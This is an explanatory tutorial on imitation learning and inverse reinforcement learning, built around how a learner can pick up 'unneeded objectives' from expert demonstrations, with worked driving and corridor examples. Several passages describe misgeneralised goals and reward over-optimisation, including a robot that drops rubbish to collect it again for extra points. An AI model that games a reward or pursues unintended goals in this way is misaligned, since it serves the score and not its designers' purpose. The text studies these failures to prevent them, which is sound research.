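# Learning from expert demonstrations without acquiring unneeded objectives

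## Copying actions and inferring aims: the two ways to learn from an expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers use it to train self-driving cars and robot arms, and chatbot developers use it with example answers as the demonstrations. The system can learn in two ways. It can copy the expert's actions in each situation, or it can infer what the expert was trying to achieve, express that aim as a score, and search for behaviour that scores well.

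Whether a system copies an expert's actions or infers the expert's aims, it may learn more than its trainers wanted. A demonstration records the expert's skill together with personal habits and chance circumstances, without marking which is which. A system trained on it can therefore end up pursuing something the task doesn't require.

### A driver on a three-lane road

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulated three-lane highway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, so the driver only steers. The driver picks one of five actions ten times a second: steer to the left, middle or right lane, or drive off the road along its left or right side. Because the car cannot brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

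The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (which include the positions of the driver's car and the others), a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. The driver does not control the other cars, so the same action can lead to different states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that helps predict the future. A single photograph of the road would not be enough to serve as a state, because it does not show how fast the other cars are moving.

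A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function gives a number for each state or action that says how good it is: perhaps −1 for hitting a car and +0.1 for keeping to the right lane. The total over a run is the return. Later rewards usually count for less, through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a crash ten steps ahead weighs about 35% as much as a crash now. A driver who collects a reward of 1 at every step, forever, has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, a sum that the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) works through. (Ten steps are one second on this highway, so a sensible driver needs a γ much closer to 1.)

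Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, largely by trial and error, for the policy with the highest expected return. Someone has to write that reward function, which can be difficult even for a familiar task. Abbeel and Ng list some of what a driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Both could drive, but neither felt able to put exact weights on these things. They report that in practice engineers adjust the reward function until the behaviour looks right. It is easier to demonstrate the task, and two minutes of driving in the simulator produce 1,200 recorded states.

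### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's next action from the current state. The goal is to minimise the average prediction error over the states in the demonstrations. When the policy is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the words written so far, the action is the next word or piece of a word, and the procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

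The weak point is the phrase "over the states in the demonstrations". Those states resulted from the expert's good driving, but once the clone drives, its own actions determine what it sees next. If it drifts thirty centimetres to the left of where the expert would have been, the data contain no example of how to get back, because the expert was never there. The clone's next action is then more likely to be wrong than its last, and its errors grow as it moves further from the states in the demonstrations.

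Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, measured on the expert's own states. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost something between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because there are T occasions for a first mistake, each with a chance of about ε, and one mistake can spoil as many as T steps. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, T²ε = 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100, so the bound does not rule out failure at all 100 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the figure would be Tε = 1.

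This is a worst case, but real problems can come near it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a problem of predicting a sequence from its own previous outputs. With the same 1% error rate and 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 expected mistakes. The bound is much worse for longer tasks. A driving policy that acts 20 times a second makes 1,200 decisions a minute, and to keep the bound to one extra unit of cost per minute, ε would have to be below one in 1.4 million. Language models face the same problem because each word they write becomes part of the next input, and the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the quadratic bound for that setting. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that later theory has found settings in which the guarantee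 does not worsen with the length of the task.

Experimental results are mixed. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) cloned a simulator's autopilot from about 3.3 hours of driving, and the resulting policy drove for hours without a collision, including on routes outside the training data. That is far better than the bound suggests. But the car was alone on the road, and Kieto observed its runs without a controlled benchmark. The recordings also began with the car slightly off-centre and at a slight angle, so the data contained some small corrections.

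Traffic makes copying an expert harder. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) examined SimLingo, a widely used driving model trained on fixed expert data. Collisions accounted for roughly 80% of its failed routes, and near-collisions were much more common when the model drove than in its training data.

In the early remedy, which Ross and colleagues named DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner acts and the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches. The learner then trains again with these answers added to its data. Its shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to T, provided that an expert could quickly recover from the learner's mistakes. The method requires an expert to be available during training, but it is still useful. Zhong and colleagues used a variant of it to raise SimLingo's driving score on a benchmark of long routes from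 22 to 45.

A clone can also predict the right action from the wrong cue, and this problem matters more than drift for the question of unwanted aims. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the dashboard can fit the recordings very well with the rule "brake when the light is on". The rule is useless on the road, because the light stays off until the car brakes. If the dashboard is hidden, the same training yields a policy that attends to pedestrians.

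They then produced the effect deliberately by printing the previous action on the screen of several video games. In Pong, the clone that could see the previous action predicted held-out expert moves better than the clone that could not, but it played worse. They point to the same pattern in earlier driving experiments, where policies with access to the car's recent path fitted the expert more closely but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for policies without it, though the results varied widely. So a better score on the demonstrations is weak evidence that the learner has picked up what the expert was responding to.

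### Inferring the reward instead

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is good or optimal, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on that function. Abbeel and Ng justify inferring the reward first by saying that their field presupposes the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

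Succinctness is the easiest of these to see. A policy for highway driving has to cover every arrangement of cars, while the reward function that Abbeel and Ng infer is a list of 15 weights, one for each feature of the situation, such as the lane or the distance to the nearest car. Fewer weights take fewer demonstrations to estimate. In a separate experiment on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, their learner had only 64 weights to estimate, and it approached the expert's performance after far fewer demonstrations than the methods that copied actions. Part of that advantage arose because the learner was given the division of the grid into the blocks on which the true reward depended.

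A person can also read a short list of weights. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove the simulator for two minutes in each of several styles. For the "nice" style, the inferred weight on collisions was −0.077, and the weight on the right lane was +0.032, compared with about +0.008 for each of the other two lanes. For the "nasty" style, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight on collisions was +0.234. Anyone reading that positive weight could tell before the car moved that it would try to hit other cars. A cloned network that had learned the same habit would have no such readable weights, so a person could judge it only by its behaviour. Abbeel and Ng add that their theory guarantees performance but nothing about the individual weights.

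Inferred aims can also transfer to situations where copied actions fail. The Stanford lecture notes *Imitation Learning* compare two learners that watch an expert cross a city as fast as possible. One memorises that the expert turns right at a certain junction, which doesn't help it at junctions the expert never visited. The other notices that the expert picks roads with high speed limits and no stop signs, and can look for such roads anywhere. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about changes in the transition probabilities. On a wet highway, the car responds differently to the wheel, so the expert's recorded steering is wrong. The aim of avoiding collisions still applies, and the learner can work out new steering from it. The same is true if the learner's vehicle is longer or slower than the expert's.

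All this holds only if the inferred reward is the right one, and demonstrations alone cannot show whether it is, because many reward functions explain the same driving. The method also takes more resources than cloning, since the learner needs a simulator or a real road to practise on. Another risk is that the learner will include an irrelevant detail in its reward function and pursue it as a goal, whereas a clone that absorbed the same detail would misjudge some situations without pursuing it.

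### Aims that the task never called for

Suppose the expert recorded every demonstration while driving home from work at dusk. The expert does not care about dusk, but dim light is present in every recorded state, just as good lane-keeping is.

An *unneeded objective* is an aim that the learner adopts even though neither the task nor the demonstrations require it. If the car waits for dusk once it can choose its own departure time, it has acquired an unneeded objective, because every demonstration makes just as much sense without it.

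IRL usually produces an unneeded objective through *reward overfitting*, in which the learned reward favors incidental features of the demonstrations instead of what the expert cared about. Suppose the learner infers its reward by comparing the expert's drives, all at dusk, with its own practice drives, which take place at all hours. Dim light separates the two sets more cleanly than anything about lanes or gaps, so it gets a positive weight, say 0.05 per step. Nobody will notice while the car drives only at dusk, because with γ = 0.9 the weight adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the return of every policy on an unending drive, which doesn't change which policy is best. The weight begins to matter once the light depends on the car's decisions.

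Abbeel and Ng's weights may contain a small example of this. In one of the styles, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, running into any that were there. The inferred reward gave collisions a weight of +0.009, which slightly favours them, although the driver was indifferent to them. This did no harm in that case, and the learned policy collided slightly less often than the demonstrator. More data of the same sort would not reliably remove such a weight. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which learned rewards relied on the wrong features even after large numbers of human comparisons between runs. Likewise, a few drives at noon might help the car, while a hundred more at dusk would not.

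*Reward over-optimisation* is a different failure, in which a policy raises a learned reward in ways that no longer reflect good behaviour. This can happen even when the reward is reasonable on everything the expert did. For example, a reward might give credit for a large gap to the nearest car in the same lane, and only a small penalty for leaving the road, which the expert did briefly and rarely. Under a thorough search, the top-scoring policy drives on the grass for the whole trip, because a car on the verge has no one else in its lane. The penalty was this small in the "nice" style, where the weight on the right-hand verge was −0.0035. Presumably the positive weight on the right lane, not this penalty, kept the car on the tarmac.

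The Stanford notes describe a robot with a hand-written reward of one point for each piece of rubbish it collects. The robot learns to drop the rubbish and pick it up again to earn more points. Such over-optimisation gets worse as the search improves, because a weaker learner might never find the loophole. Overfitting is a different problem, in which the reward is wrong before any search begins.

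A cloned policy has no separate reward function, so neither of these failures applies to it directly. It can still depend on dusk, as the clone in the dashboard example depends on the brake light, and so drive badly at noon. Whether such a dependence could ever amount to an aim is disputed.

*Conditioned imitation* also copies the expert, but gives the user some control over what gets copied. The policy receives a label along with the state, and the user sets the label to the outcome, goal or trait they want. Kieto mentions an early version for driving in which the label is a navigation command. Without the command, a clone that has seen the expert turn both left and right at the same junction cannot tell which way to turn. Trainers could also mark each recorded drive as "crashed" or "arrived safely", train on all of them, and always ask for "arrived safely" afterwards. Training remains plain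 supervised learning, with no reward function to overfit, though the policy can still drift into states that no demonstration covers. A label can only separate what varies in the data. If some drives took place at dusk and others at noon, the learner can tie the habits of dusk driving to a "dusk" label, and the user can then leave them out by asking for noon. But the learner cannot find out what "dusk" refers to if every drive took place at dusk, because the label never changes.

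## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour, and how a penalty picks a simple one

A driver who keeps to the right lane may like that lane or may be preparing to exit, and a recording of the driving would look the same either way. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. They worked out exactly which rewards belong to the set, then proposed a rule for choosing one.

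### Which rewards fit

Suppose the world has a finite number of states and the reward depends only on the state, so a list R can hold one reward per state. Let a₁ be the expert's action in each state, even if that action differs between states. Let P₁ be the table that gives, for each state, the probability of each next state after the expert's action, and let Pₐ be the same table for another action a.

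Following the expert's policy forever yields, from each state, the expected return

V = R + γP₁R + γ²P₁²R + … = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R,

where I is the identity matrix. Someone who takes action a once and then goes back to the expert's policy gets R + γPₐV instead. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no single deviation of this kind pays in any state, which is the starting point of the derivation that Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives in lecture slides. The current reward R appears on both sides and cancels, and dividing by γ leaves

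(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

That is one inequality for each state and each alternative action.

If every reward is zero, the left-hand side is zero and the inequality holds. All policies then earn the same, so the expert's is as good as any other. The same is true if the reward is equal in all states. More recordings of the expert would not rule out these rewards, because the inequalities are already based on complete knowledge of the expert's policy.

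The set contains much more than these empty solutions. If two rewards both satisfy the inequalities, so does their sum. A learner can therefore add any other member of the set to the expert's true reward and still explain the expert's behaviour perfectly. For example, if every drive takes place at dusk, the learner can add the bonus for dim light.

### Preferring a clear winner and small rewards

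Ng and Russell's remedy is to choose, among the rewards that fit, the one that maximises

(sum over states of the expert's margin over the next-best action) − λ × (sum over states of |R(s)|),

with no reward larger in size than some fixed bound. The margin in a state is the left-hand side of the inequality for whichever alternative action comes closest to the expert's. An all-zero reward has a margin of zero, so any reward that separates the expert's action from the others now beats it, provided λ is small. The bound is necessary because doubling every reward doubles the margin, and without a limit there would be no maximum.

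The second term is the penalty. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, it works like regularisation in supervised learning, and its absolute values push most rewards to exactly zero. The whole problem is a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Brown University (2024) teaches a variant that sums the margins over all the other actions, which is equivalent when there are only two actions.

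A small example shows what the penalty does. Three states lie in a row, numbered from left to right. The available actions are left and right, and a move into the wall at either end leaves the mover in place. The expert always moves right, and γ is 0.9. Under the expert's policy, the returns are

V₃ = R₃ + 0.9R₃ + 0.81R₃ + … = 10R₃
V₂ = R₂ + 0.9V₃ = R₂ + 9R₃
V₁ = R₁ + 0.9V₂ = R₁ + 0.9R₂ + 8.1R₃.

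The margin in each state is the return from where "right" leads, minus the return from where "left" leads.

| State | Right leads to | Left leads to | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | V₂ − V₁ = −R₁ + 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃ |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | V₃ − V₁ = −R₁ − 0.9R₂ + 1.9R₃ |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | V₃ − V₂ = −R₂ + R₃ |

The sum is −2R₁ − 1.8R₂ + 3.8R₃. (The actual differences in return are 0.9 times as large, because the inequality drops a factor of γ.)

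All three margins must be at least zero, and many rewards meet this condition. For example, the rewards 0.8, 0 and 1 describe an expert who likes state 1 almost as much as state 3. This expert still moves right, because doing so earns 0.8 + 8.1 = 8.9, while staying in state 1 forever would earn 8.

Suppose the bound on each reward is 1. Giving state 3 a reward of 1 adds 3.8 to the summed margin and λ to the penalty, so it increases the margin minus the penalty as long as λ is below 3.8. The same calculation gives thresholds of 2 and 1.8 for the other two states.

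| λ | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| between 1.8 and 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| between 2 and 3.8 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row satisfies all three inequalities. With a small λ, the learner assigns negative reward to states 1 and 2, which the demonstrations do not require. This makes no difference in the original corridor, but suppose someone walls off state 3 and opens an exit from state 1 to a place where the reward is always zero. Staying put now gives the learner a reward of −1 per step, for a total of −10, so it would accept a penalty of up to 9 to get out. A learner that assigns reward only to state 3 would accept no penalty. A λ between 2 and 3.8 removes the unneeded objective. A λ above 3.8 also removes the needed one, leaving the learner with no reason to do anything.

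One way to set λ is to raise it until just before the whole reward vanishes, but this works here only by luck. The order in which rewards disappear depends on how well each one separates right from left in this corridor, which may have little to do with what the expert cares about. Suppose an expert only wants to avoid state 1, so the true rewards are −1, 0 and 0. The margins are 1, 1 and 0, so always moving right is optimal for this expert too. No value of λ recovers the true rewards, because state 3 has the largest coefficient and the method therefore rewards it whenever it returns any nonzero reward. At λ = 3, the method infers an unneeded objective, reaching state 3, and misses the real one, avoiding state 1.

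The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats a criticism from 2010 that margin methods treat the demonstration as a clear winner over every alternative, although real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. If the expert in the corridor slips once and moves left in state 3, taking the recording at face value means that both actions are optimal there, which forces R₂ = R₃ and rules out the reward for state 3 alone. Later margin methods allow some slack for such slips, and others assume that the expert is noisy.

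### What more recordings cannot settle

A noisy expert who picks better actions more often is in one way more informative than an expert who always picks the best one. How often the noisy expert picks each action shows how much better some actions are than others, not just which is best. Even so, many different rewards would fit unlimited demonstrations from this expert in a single environment.

Much of that family comes from *potential-based shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

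γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run that starts in s₀, the changes add up to [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …, where every term cancels except −Φ(s₀). Every policy's return from s₀ shifts by this same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

Suppose a driver leaves work and can go straight home or take the road past a lake. Give the lake a potential of 100 and everywhere else zero, with γ = 0.9. Arriving at the lake now earns an extra 90, and leaving it costs an extra 100. The cost comes one step later, so it counts for 90, and the detour is worth exactly what it was before. A learner with this reward would pass the lake no more often than the expert does, and nobody could find the extra terms by studying recorded trips. They start to matter if a trip can end at the lake, because the learner then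 collects the 90 and never pays it back. (The formal definition excludes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run can end.)

A penalty on absolute rewards helps here. The lake terms add nothing to the expert's margin but add 190 to the sum of absolute rewards, so any positive λ penalises them. But the penalty can also favour shaped rewards over the true ones when shaping makes that sum smaller.

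Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole family for an expert with a known level of noise. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and let α measure the noise. Choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward,

f(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states),

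makes π the expert's best noisy policy and v(s) the value of being in state s. The recordings fix π and place no restriction on v.

Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. For a noisy expert in the corridor, there are six rewards, three observed probabilities and three free numbers. The recordings don't show how much the expert likes an action for its own sake and how much for where it leads. One extreme choice is v = 0, which gives f = α log π(a|s). Under that reward, the expert doesn't care about consequences and likes an action more the more often it takes it.

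This limit does not depend on the algorithm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that when two rewards produce the same distribution of recordings, no estimator can tell them apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result beyond finite lists of states and adds that the reward can also take any value on events that never occur under the expert's policy. For example, if a driver never goes out at noon, the reward for doing so could be anything.

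*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity about the reward as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For the usual kind of noisy expert, all the fitting rewards rank policies identically, as long as the learner acts in the same environment with the same discount factor.

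Two rewards that rank behaviours the same way in one environment can rank them differently in another. When an action has several possible outcomes, the expert responds only to the average reward over those outcomes, so a learner can move reward between outcomes without contradicting the recordings, as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) illustrate this with a slippery grid in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Steering right there takes the vehicle straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward gives +1 for any rightward movement, −1 for any leftward movement and 0 for straight up or down. A second gives −1 for straight right and +2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery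 grid, steering right earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second reward, the same as under the first, and the averages for the other directions also match. On a dry grid, where the vehicle goes where it is steered, it would steer right to maximise the first reward and left to maximise the second.

### Watching the same expert under different conditions

Recordings from a second environment can remove most of this freedom. Cao and colleagues consider two noisy experts who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or in how the world responds to their actions. Each expert's policy gives an expression for the reward, with its own unknown v. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates the reward and leaves one linear equation per state and action, with two unknowns per state. If the two settings differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant.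 In the corridor, two different discount factors are enough.

The added constant matters only if the learner can affect when the run ends, because a small bonus per step then rewards it for prolonging the run.

It's hard to arrange for an expert to demonstrate a task under two discount factors. It's easier to vary the conditions, for example by recording the same driver on dry roads and on ice. But the two settings must differ substantially. Cao and colleagues note that when they are nearly alike, the equations become unstable, and small errors in the estimated policies turn into large errors in the reward.

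The choice of environment can matter more than the number of demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds that share the same reward features but have different layouts. Teaching in one layout recovers a reward that works in both. Teaching only in the other leaves the reward ambiguous, even with unlimited feedback, because its routes do not force enough trade-offs between the features. A reward learned this way can fail in the first layout.

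A learner may also not need to identify the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently different environments will transfer to new ones, even when the exact reward remains unknown. The proof requires the environments' transition tables to be linearly independent, meaning that no table is a weighted sum of the others.

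### Separating aims from mistakes

These results assume that the expert pursues its aims either perfectly or with a kind of noise the trainer knows, but people do neither. A driver who always brakes late may want a safe gap and misjudge speed, or may judge speed perfectly and enjoy near misses. A learner that assumes occasional random slips will favour the second explanation, because random slips would not make the driver brake late every time. If the driver was in fact misjudging speed, the learner will aim for near misses that the driver never wanted.

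Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot identify a person's reward. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which converts the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The observed policy is p(R). For any reward, some planner produces exactly the observed policy, so observing the policy rules out no reward. Recording the driver in more cities does not help as it did for Cao and colleagues, because a suitably odd planner can account for the behaviour there too. They add that, whatever policy the learner adopts, there is a compatible reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

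The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as the absolute-value penalty crudely does. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They describe three absurd planner-reward pairs that fit any behaviour. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts by a fixed rule. In the second, the person wants only to perform the actions they perform. In the third, the person hates those actions and always picks the most hated one.

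All three are short. Applying a planner to a reward gives the policy, so a program for any fitting pair is also, with one more line, a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. Each absurd pair needs only the policy and a line or two more, which puts it close to the minimum. (The argument excludes contrived programming languages, such as one in which a single character stands for the true pair.)

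They also show that reversing both the reward and the planner in the true explanation adds almost no complexity. If a driver wants safety and pursues it fairly well, the same behaviour fits a driver who wants danger and is correspondingly bad at getting it. A planner that minimises reward can be described about as briefly as one that maximises it, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a reward from its opposite.

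The remaining step is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. Their example is anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But a long explanation can still be the shortest one available, because a complicated brain produced the behaviour, and the shortest program for that behaviour might have to describe the brain's aims and biases anyway. Their reasoning would also count against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since "whatever happened, happened" could always be proposed as a law. This objection weakens the case that simplicity favours the absurd pairs, but it does not rule out the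 reversed pair, which remains about as simple as the true one.

Choosing between these explanations requires some assumption about people, and even a modest one may help a lot. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and they hope that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, would settle the rest. For example, assuming that drivers are usually better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the explanation that a driver seeks danger and keeps failing to find it. Late braking would require a more specific assumption, such as that people generally misjudge speed, because both explanations of it describe a fairly competent driver.

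Early attempts at this in practice had mixed results. One approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a 2019 study that learned the planner and the reward in separate steps found significant practical difficulties.

A cloned policy avoids the problem, since it can reproduce late braking without anyone deciding whether the driver meant to brake late. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong likewise distinguishes predicting people from working out what they want. But when the learner is supposed to do better than the expert, someone must decide which parts of the expert's behaviour were errors.

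### A slightly wrong model of the expert

Even when a trainer's model of the expert is nearly right, the inferred reward can be far from correct. Skalse and Abate showed this mathematically for the standard models.

They compare rewards using a distance based on how each one ranks all possible policies. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the reverse. Almost all pairs of rewards are close to 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward at that distance from the true one is about as useful as one chosen at random. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. The same is true if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong.

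For example, on the road past the lake, the bonus of 90 and the later cost of 100 cancel when the discount factor is 0.9. If the real factor is 0.89, the cost counts for only 89, and the detour gains 1. But the potential of 100 was arbitrary. With a potential of 10,000 the gain is 100, and a large enough potential can outweigh everything else in the reward. At 0.9, all these versions fit the recordings equally well.

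Small errors in the observed policy can do even more damage, because they can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. An expert who is almost indifferent between left and right chooses each about half the time. A faint preference for left and a faint preference for right then produce nearly identical recordings, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. Requiring rewards to be of a reasonable size does not solve this, because shaping terms can make a reward large enough while the underlying preference stays faint. A wrong guess about how noisy the expert is, however, is harmless because it rescales the inferred reward without changing its ranking of policies.

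These are worst-case results, in which a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee. Experiments suggest that accuracy declines more gradually in ordinary cases. Skalse and Abate cite work from 2021 that tested many models of human decision-making from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The worst-case results also matter less for a learner that only has to imitate the expert. Skalse and Abate say the inferred reward then need not match the expert's real intentions, as long as it helps the imitation.

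They suggest that restricting the permitted rewards could rule out the worst pairs. An absolute-value penalty is one such restriction, since a potential of 10,000 at the lake would incur a very large penalty. But the restriction must also allow the true reward, and in the corridor, the method could never return the true reward of the expert who only wanted to avoid state 1.

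## Apprenticeship learning: matching the expert on a fixed list of features

A learner can do as well as an expert without finding out the expert's true reward. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm relies on this. The trainer lists measurable features, such as which lane the car is in and how far away the nearest car is. The learner then looks for a policy that accumulates about as much of each feature as the expert does. Abbeel and Ng called the task apprenticeship learning, and the name now also covers other ways of using demonstrations to find a policy about as good as the expert's.

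### Reducing a policy to a few totals

The method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

Each feature φ takes a value between 0 and 1 in every state. The feature "in the right lane", for example, is 1 when the car is in that lane and 0 otherwise. The trainer supplies the features, but nobody knows the weights. To limit their scale, Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1.

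The weights stay the same at every step, so they come outside the sum when the learner adds up the rewards of a run:

expected return of policy π = w · µ(π), where µ(π) = the average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

The dot means multiplying each weight by its matching total and adding the results. The k totals in µ(π) are the policy's *feature expectations*. With γ = 0.9, a car that never leaves the right lane has a total of 10 for the right-lane feature.

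Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, µ_E. Then, for any weights,

|w · µ(π) − w · µ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖µ(π) − µ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: if two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry, the sum of the results is never more than the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The weights have length at most 1 because their absolute values add up to at most 1. The two returns therefore differ by at most ε, whatever the true weights are.

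This avoids the ambiguity Ng and Russell described, because the learner no longer has to choose among the rewards that fit. But the guarantee covers only the environment in which the learner matched the totals. On an icy road, the totals for both the learner's policy and the expert's would change, and they might no longer match.

The learner estimates the expert's totals by adding up the discounted features along each recording and averaging over the recordings. It can cut each recording short, since with γ = 0.9 the steps after the fiftieth contribute at most about 0.5% of the largest possible total.

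### Finding a policy that matches

The learner still has to find a policy with the right totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does this by repeatedly guessing a reward:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights. Compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

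Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step. Like Ng and Russell's method, it searches for a reward under which the expert clearly outperforms other policies, but it compares the expert only with the policies already in the collection. The calculation is the same one used in a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Here one group is the expert's single point and the other is the collection.

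When the algorithm stops, for any choice of weights, at least one policy in the collection scores at most ε below the expert. This includes the true weights, but they are unknown, so the learner cannot identify which policy does this well under them. A person can look through the policies and pick one, or the learner can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. The learner sets these probabilities to bring that average as close as possible to the expert's feature expectations.

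Suppose the two features are time in the right lane and time spent tailgating, with γ = 0.9. The expert's totals are (6, 1). The learner starts with a policy whose totals are (2, 0), which mostly keeps out of the right lane and never tailgates. The expert's totals are higher by (4, 1). The weight vector of length 1 that maximizes the weighted difference points in the same direction, with weights of about 0.97 for the right lane and 0.24 for tailgating. Suppose the best policy under these weights has totals of (10, 2). It never leaves the right lane, and it tailgates twice as much as the expert.

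| Policy | Right lane | Tailgating | Return under the guessed weights (0.97, 0.24) | Return under weights (0.2, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| Half-and-half mixture | 6 | 1 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Expert | 6 | 1 | 6.1 | 0.4 |

The expert's totals are exactly halfway between those of the two policies, so any weights that put the expert ahead of one policy put it behind the other. The margin is zero and the algorithm stops. An equal mix of the two policies matches the expert's totals.

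Neither policy drives like the expert. On half its trips the car stays in the right lane and follows too closely, and on the other half it mostly avoids that lane. A regular passenger would notice the inconsistency and might mind it, but the guarantee doesn't account for that. It covers only averages over many trips, and only rewards that add up the listed features. Many other policies could have the same feature totals, and later maximum-entropy methods add a rule for choosing among them.

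The last column of the table shows how wrong the guessed weights can be. Suppose the expert mildly likes the right lane and strongly dislikes tailgating, with weights of 0.2 and −0.8. All four rows then earn 0.4, so the expert is optimal as long as no other policy earns more. The algorithm's only guess, however, gave tailgating a positive weight. The learner is safe here because it matches the expert's totals. A trainer who discarded the policies, kept the guessed weights and optimised for them on a different road would give the car the unneeded objective of tailgating.

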